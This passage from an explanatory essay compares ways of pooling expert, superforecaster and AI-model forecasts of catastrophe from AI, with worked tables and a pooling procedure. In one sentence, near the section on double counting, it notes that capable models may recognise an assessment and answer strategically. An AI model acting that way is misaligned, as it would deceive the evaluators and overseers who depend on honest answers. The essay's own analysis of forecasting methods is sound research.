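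If testers find the dangerous abilities, the gap between the two estimates in this example widens, even though the skeptic's estimate more than doubles, because that change is small in percentage points. The mean of the two estimates, now 10.1%, would become 10.6% if testers find the abilities and 8.0% if they don't. The logarithmic pool would move from 1.7% to 2.6% or 0.6%, a much larger change in proportion. How much a crux matters to someone pooling forecasts therefore depends on the pooling rule.

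The most useful cruxes mostly differed between the two camps. The worried experts' best cruxes concerned progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' best ones concerned lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a useful crux for both camps. This may reflect trust in those peers' judgment, but it could also mean that opinions spread within each camp.

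Scored cruxes could give more relevant weights than benchmark forecasts do. In the example, a finding of dangerous abilities would favour the worried expert by 2 to 1, and its absence would favour the skeptic by 3 to 1. A dozen unrelated cruxes like this could shift the weights substantially. But the institute notes that its cruxes are probably related, and it leaves open how far someone who forecasts 2030 well should be trusted about 2100.

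### AI models with superforecasters' accuracy

AI models can answer far more forecasting questions than people, so they can build a long track record quickly. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to measure how accurate the models' forecasts are. About half of its questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

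In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with automated research. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from markets and platforms, where models had previously lagged.

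The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison adjusts for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before the July results, relays objections that many questions in the comparison reward access to data more than judgment and that, with enough models taking part, one may beat the superforecasters by luck. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

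Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a separate test in which ten professional forecasters on Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasters answered the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. The test also avoids a problem with some earlier claims that models had matched people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) criticises those claims for using questions that had already resolved, since information about the answers may have leaked to the models.

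In Wilson's results, the team of the ten best AI forecasters nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Choosing which models to pool by their past accuracy evidently matters a lot when many of them are weak, as in an open competition for AI forecasters.

This doesn't make the models' estimates of catastrophe as reliable as their other forecasts. Their record comes mostly from questions that resolve soon, while the four models in AIRO gave a 12.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The systems also differ, since the leaders on ForecastBench are mostly specialised forecasters, while AIRO uses general-purpose models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind.

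Alexander also reports that the models have underestimated AI progress, as people have. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Arguments about AI risk consist largely of such questions. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought models were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

The institute has started to test models on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play it again. Researchers can't replay history, but they could replay a game position thousands of times to find out whether a disaster happens in 0.4% of games or 5%, and which forecasters can tell the difference. This would directly test skill at forecasting rare events, though a forecaster who passed would still need to be right about how AI differs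 from the game.

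## The weighting schemes applied to AI risk surveys

No track record establishes whose estimate of catastrophe to trust, but we can calculate how much the pooled figure depends on that choice. The example below uses four groups with forecasts of 0.4%, 5%, 5% and 25%, which are close to the published medians for the XPT superforecasters, LEAP's experts, ESPAI's researchers and the leaders in AI safety. The surveys covered different events and dates, so the pooled figures show how sensitive the result is to the method and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

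### Twelve answers from four forecasts

With equal weights, the four forecasts have a mean of 8.9%, a median of 5% and a logarithmic pool of 4.2%. The table also shows the results when one group gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each. The last two columns show the logarithmic pool extremized by a factor of 1.5.

| Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Extremized from 50% | Extremized from 1% |
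|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 70% on the 0.4% group | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 70% on the 25% group | 18.5% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 36.2% |

The answers run from 0.1% to 36%, a wider range than the forecasts themselves.

The choice of which group to favour changes the result most. Shifting the 70% weight from the least worried group to the most worried one multiplies the linear pool by about 5 and the logarithmic pool by more than 12. The baseline has the next largest effect. Changing it from 50% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 10 in every row, and a larger extremizing factor increases this effect. With a factor of 2 and equal weights, the result is 0.2% with the 50% baseline and 16% with the 1% baseline. Using the linear pool instead of the logarithmic one raises the result by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7.

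The schemes give extra weight to different groups. Weighting by accuracy in geopolitical tournaments favours the superforecasters, while weighting by accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks favours the AI experts. Weighting by self-rated expertise in AI risk would probably favour the safety leaders. Weighting by extremity also favours the superforecasters, because their forecast of 0.4% is the furthest from 50%. Money provides no usable weights, since no market can price the event.

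None of these records justifies a weight as large as 70%. If the groups' errors are independent, the ideal weights are inversely proportional to their error variances, so a 70% share implies that one group's error variance is a seventh of every other group's. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. On the four AI outcomes where they differed sharply, the superforecasters' average Brier penalty was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58. Weighting each group by the inverse of its penalty, and generously crediting all three of the other groups with the XPT experts' record, raises the linear pool only from 8.9% to 9.5% and the logarithmic pool from 4.2% to 5.0%.

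Leaving out a group changes the pooled forecast much more. Without the safety leaders, the mean is 3.5% and the logarithmic pool is 2.2%. Without the superforecasters, they are 11.7% and 8.9%. The median stays at 5% in both cases, but a weighted median jumps to 25% once the safety leaders have more than half the weight, or to 0.4% once the superforecasters do.

### Counting people or counting groups

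If every person counts equally, the largest survey dominates, even though a survey's size depends on its budget and mailing list, which are not evidence about AI. The sources had 89 superforecasters, 277 experts (in an early LEAP wave), 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general extinction question, and 59 safety leaders, so ESPAI would supply three-quarters of the weight. If everyone had given their group's figure, the mean would be 5.4% and the logarithmic pool 4.7%. If 600 safety leaders had answered instead of 59, the mean would be 10.1%.

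The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, the 59 safety leaders and the 1,321 researchers are each worth about two independent people, so the two groups should count almost equally. Even if r is only 0.01, they are worth 37 and 93, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 instead of 22 to 1. Weighting by group is therefore usually closer to the ideal than weighting by headcount.

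But the pooler has to decide what counts as a group. If the pooler merges the two groups that gave 5%, because both consist of AI experts, the mean rises to 10.1% and the logarithmic pool falls to 4.0%. If the pooler instead splits the safety leaders into researchers and policy staff, and both subgroups give 25%, the mean is 12.1% and the logarithmic pool is 6.2%.

The pooled forecast also depends on whether each group is represented by its mean or its median. The mean is 16.2% for ESPAI's general question and 34% for the safety leaders. Using these two means instead of the groups' medians raises the equally weighted mean from 8.9% to 13.9%, a far bigger change than performance weights produce.

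### Which pool to use for a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety programme would cut its probability by a tenth. The programme's value is then $10 trillion times the probability of catastrophe.

| Forecast used | Value of the programme |
|---|---|
| 0.4% group | $40 billion |
| Either 5% group | $500 billion |
| 25% group | $2,500 billion |
| Linear pool, equal weights | $885 billion |
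| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | $420 billion |

If the programme costs $600 billion, the linear pool recommends it and the logarithmic pool does not.

The argument for the linear pool is that expected loss is proportional to probability. If one of the groups is right, and each group's weight is the probability that it is the right one, then the overall expected loss is the weighted average of the expected losses under each forecast. This equals the linear pool times the loss if the event happens. The argument does not require the linear pool to score well on other questions.

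Averaging probabilities in a linear pool works only when the quantity of interest rises in proportion to the probability. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.05% and 1%. The expected wait is 2,000 years under the first forecast and 100 years under the second, which averages 1,050 years. The linear pool of 0.525% a year implies a wait of only about 190 years. The safe general rule is to work out the consequences under each forecast and then average the results. For expected losses, this gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities.

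The logarithmic pool has a different justification. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) argues that the choice of pool should depend on the context, particularly on how people will score the forecasts, and pairs the logarithmic pool with the logarithmic score. But the linear pool minimizes the pooler's expected logarithmic penalty if one of the experts is right, whereas the logarithmic pool minimizes the experts' average extra penalty if the pool is right. The linear pool is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks that only one camp is right, even under a logarithmic score.

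The logarithmic pool's main advantage is that it typically does better than the linear pool on real data, as Neyman reports. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports the difference in Brier scores on 899 Metaculus questions.

| Pool | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

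Favouring recent forecasts improved every pool more than switching from the mean to the log odds did. Because 36% of these events happened, the table provides little evidence about pooling forecasts between 0.4% and 25% for an event that may never happen.

The logarithmic pool may also lose part of its advantage when the inputs are group medians. Taking a group's median already removes most of the random error that pulls a mean toward 50%, so that error should distort a mean of four medians less than it distorts a mean of four people's forecasts.

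The choice of pooling method also depends on what the forecasters know. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who watch different tosses of the same coin. If both have seen the same large number of tosses, the plain average of their probabilities for the next toss is close to the right answer. Similarly, if one investigator finds 10 failures in 1,000 machines and another finds 30 in a different 1,000, the combined rate is 2%, which is the mean of 1% and 3%. The logarithmic pool gives 1.7%.

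In another of their examples, one person sees the first of two tosses land heads and another sees the second land tails. Each can rule out two of the four possible sequences. The logarithmic pool over the sequences correctly puts all the probability on heads then tails, while the linear pool puts a third on each of two sequences that one of the observers knows are impossible.

### When someone answers zero

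In that example, a zero is based on something somebody observed. In a survey on AI, a zero usually means "very unlikely" or "I don't take this seriously", but the logarithmic pool treats it as proof. If the 0.4% group in the four-group example had said 0%, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever the other groups said. If it had said one in a million, the pool would be 0.55%, and the programme's value would fall from $420 billion to $55 billion. In either case, the linear pool would fall only from 8.9% to 8.8%.

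Replacing zeros with a small number can put answers in the wrong order. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps that would lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. Bates acknowledges the odd result that someone who said 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who said 100%.

The same survey's result can vary widely depending on how the answers are summarized. The respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, and multiplying their average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% comes from a model that combines the spread of answers at each step and summarizes the results with a geometric mean of odds. Any one low answer makes the product low, so low products are common.

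Combining different people's answers step by step can also lower the result before any pooling rule is applied. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and one person gives each a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Their overall estimates are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. If a model draws each step at random from either person, the average falls to 12.5%, because most of the combinations mix a worried person's answers with a skeptic's. Pooling each person's overall estimate avoids this.

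### Counting the same evidence twice

The four groups are not independent sources of evidence. A safety leader may also have answered ESPAI or sit on the LEAP panel, and people in all four groups have read many of the same essays. No organiser has published how far the memberships overlap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, warns that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

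Disease forecasting shows how much bias and correlated errors can limit the benefit of pooling. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the pooled COVID-19 forecasts of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The pool's error was 34% lower than a simple baseline's, while the best single model's was 33% lower. The pool's reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The models fell into a few families, and errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95. Averaging within each family first, and then across families, keeps larger families from getting more weight.

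A pool should also be extremized less when the groups' information overlaps. The formula for forecasters who share a fraction of their information gives an extremizing factor of about 1.08 for four groups that share 90% of it. The equally weighted logarithmic pool of 4.2% then becomes 3.3% from a baseline of 50% and 4.7% from a baseline of 1%, instead of 0.9% and 8.4%. If the groups have mostly read the same things, the choice of baseline therefore makes little difference.

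AI models are the clearest case of double counting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that different models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77. By the formula given earlier, three such models count as 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper's own estimate is about 1.3), and the 241 models in Kauk's survey would count as 1.3. The correlation comes from questions with known answers, and nobody can measure it for forecasts of catastrophe.

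Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that models tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families. On three of the four data sets, pooling 14 or 15 models barely reduced their bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. Training on similar text could explain the shared errors, as could the items themselves.

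Results for larger models are more encouraging. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models made highly correlated forecasts, but the best combinations mixed accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed a lot because its forecasts were less like the rest. Someone pooling forecasts can look for such models using questions that resolve soon, but not using questions about catastrophe itself.

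Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is also raises a problem of circularity. Jackson and colleagues note that the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed, and that more capable models may recognise an assessment and answer strategically. Anyone pooling forecasts can reasonably show the models' figure beside the human ones without counting it as another independent group.

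### One number or several

A single pooled figure does not show how much the groups disagree. If all four groups had said 8.85%, the linear pool would be the same, and the $600 billion programme would still have an expected net benefit of $285 billion, but there would be no value in finding out which group is right. With the actual forecasts, the programme is worth $1,900 billion more than it costs if the 25% group is right, and it should not go ahead if any other group is right. If each group has a one-in-four chance of being right, someone who could find out before deciding would expect a net benefit of $475 billion. Finding out would therefore be worth up to $190 billion, the difference between $475 billion and $285 billion.

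RAND's review goes further and advises against treating forecasts as independent data points to average. It recommends identifying the view of technological change behind each forecast, then testing plans against all of those views. It notes that military planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probability. The review concerns the arrival of AGI, but its advice also applies to forecasts of catastrophe. Spending that makes sense at 0.4% doesn't require a pooled figure. In the example, that includes any version of the programme costing less than $40 billion.

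The review also says there is "no empirical basis" for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters on AGI. That is slightly too strong for AI risk, because the XPT scored both groups on the same questions. They scored nearly the same, which supports roughly equal weights, so in practice this conclusion is close to the review's position.

Participants at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling nearly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues suggest two ways to use them. One is to average the models, as weather forecasters do when they weight each model by its predictive skill. For AI catastrophe, however, there are no outcomes from which to estimate that skill. The other is to treat disagreement among the models as information about which assumptions matter most.

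They add that models with very different estimates may still rank the available measures in the same order. For all four groups, a programme that cuts the risk by a tenth is better than one of equal cost that cuts it by a twentieth, whether the risk is 0.4% or 25%. The pooled probability matters when the money could go to something unrelated, such as malaria. In practice the groups may also disagree about how much each programme would help, and a pooled probability of catastrophe can't settle that.

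The right summary also depends on how it will be used. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a limit on acceptable risk may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates, while lower bounds can be enough for setting priorities. A regulator who must stop a system if its risk could plausibly exceed 10% should read the 25% group's reasons, since a regulator who looked only at a logarithmic pool of 4.2% would approve the system without considering them.

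Someone setting a budget or an insurance premium needs a single figure. If the published source doesn't supply one, they will choose one themselves, probably from the group they like. Publishing a pooled figure alongside each group's figure at least makes the weights visible.

### A procedure

1. Write down the event, the deadline and the decision that the figure will inform. Use only forecasts of that event, and don't try to convert answers to other questions.
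2. Put sources that share members or training data into the same family, and average within each family first.
3. Start with equal weights for the families. Before calculating anything, write down any reason for departing from them and how far it justifies going.
4. Use the linear pool to calculate an expected loss. Use the logarithmic pool for a best guess if the forecasters seem to hold different pieces of evidence. Replace zeros with a stated minimum, then repeat the calculation with a minimum ten times lower.
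5. Don't extremize unless you can defend both a shared starting point and an estimate of how much evidence the families share.
6. Repeat the calculation with 70% of the weight on each family in turn, then with each family left out.
7. Publish the separate forecasts with the pooled one, and say which choices would change the decision.

Three of the published medians are for nearly the same question, whether AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of people by 2100. The median was 2.1% among the XPT's superforecasters, 12% among its AI experts and 5% among LEAP's experts. Steps 3 to 6 give these results.

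| Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 70% on the XPT superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 70% on LEAP's experts | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 70% on the XPT's AI experts | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| XPT superforecasters left out | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| LEAP's experts left out | 7.1% | 5.1% |
| XPT's AI experts left out | 3.6% | 3.3% |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, whereas the same two pools differed by a factor of 18 in the four-group example. The gap is smaller partly because the questions now match and partly because the safety leaders, whose survey didn't cover this event, are excluded. The XPT figures date from 2022. With the same costs as before, a $300 billion programme would be worth paying for under every figure in the table, but not under the superforecasters' own 2.1%.
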